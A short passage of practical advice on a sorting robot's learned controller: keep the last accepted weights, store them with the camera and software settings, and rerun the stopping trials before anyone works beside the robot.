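The owner should keep the last accepted weights and start the new attempt from them. Repairing the rejected copy with a burst of stopping practice could damage its sorting in turn, as the alternating rounds did in the three-weight controller. The owner should store the weights with the movement scale, control software and camera settings. If someone has moved the camera since the last accepted test, restoring the old weights doesn't restore the setup that was tested, and the stopping trials have to be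 run again before anyone works beside the robot.
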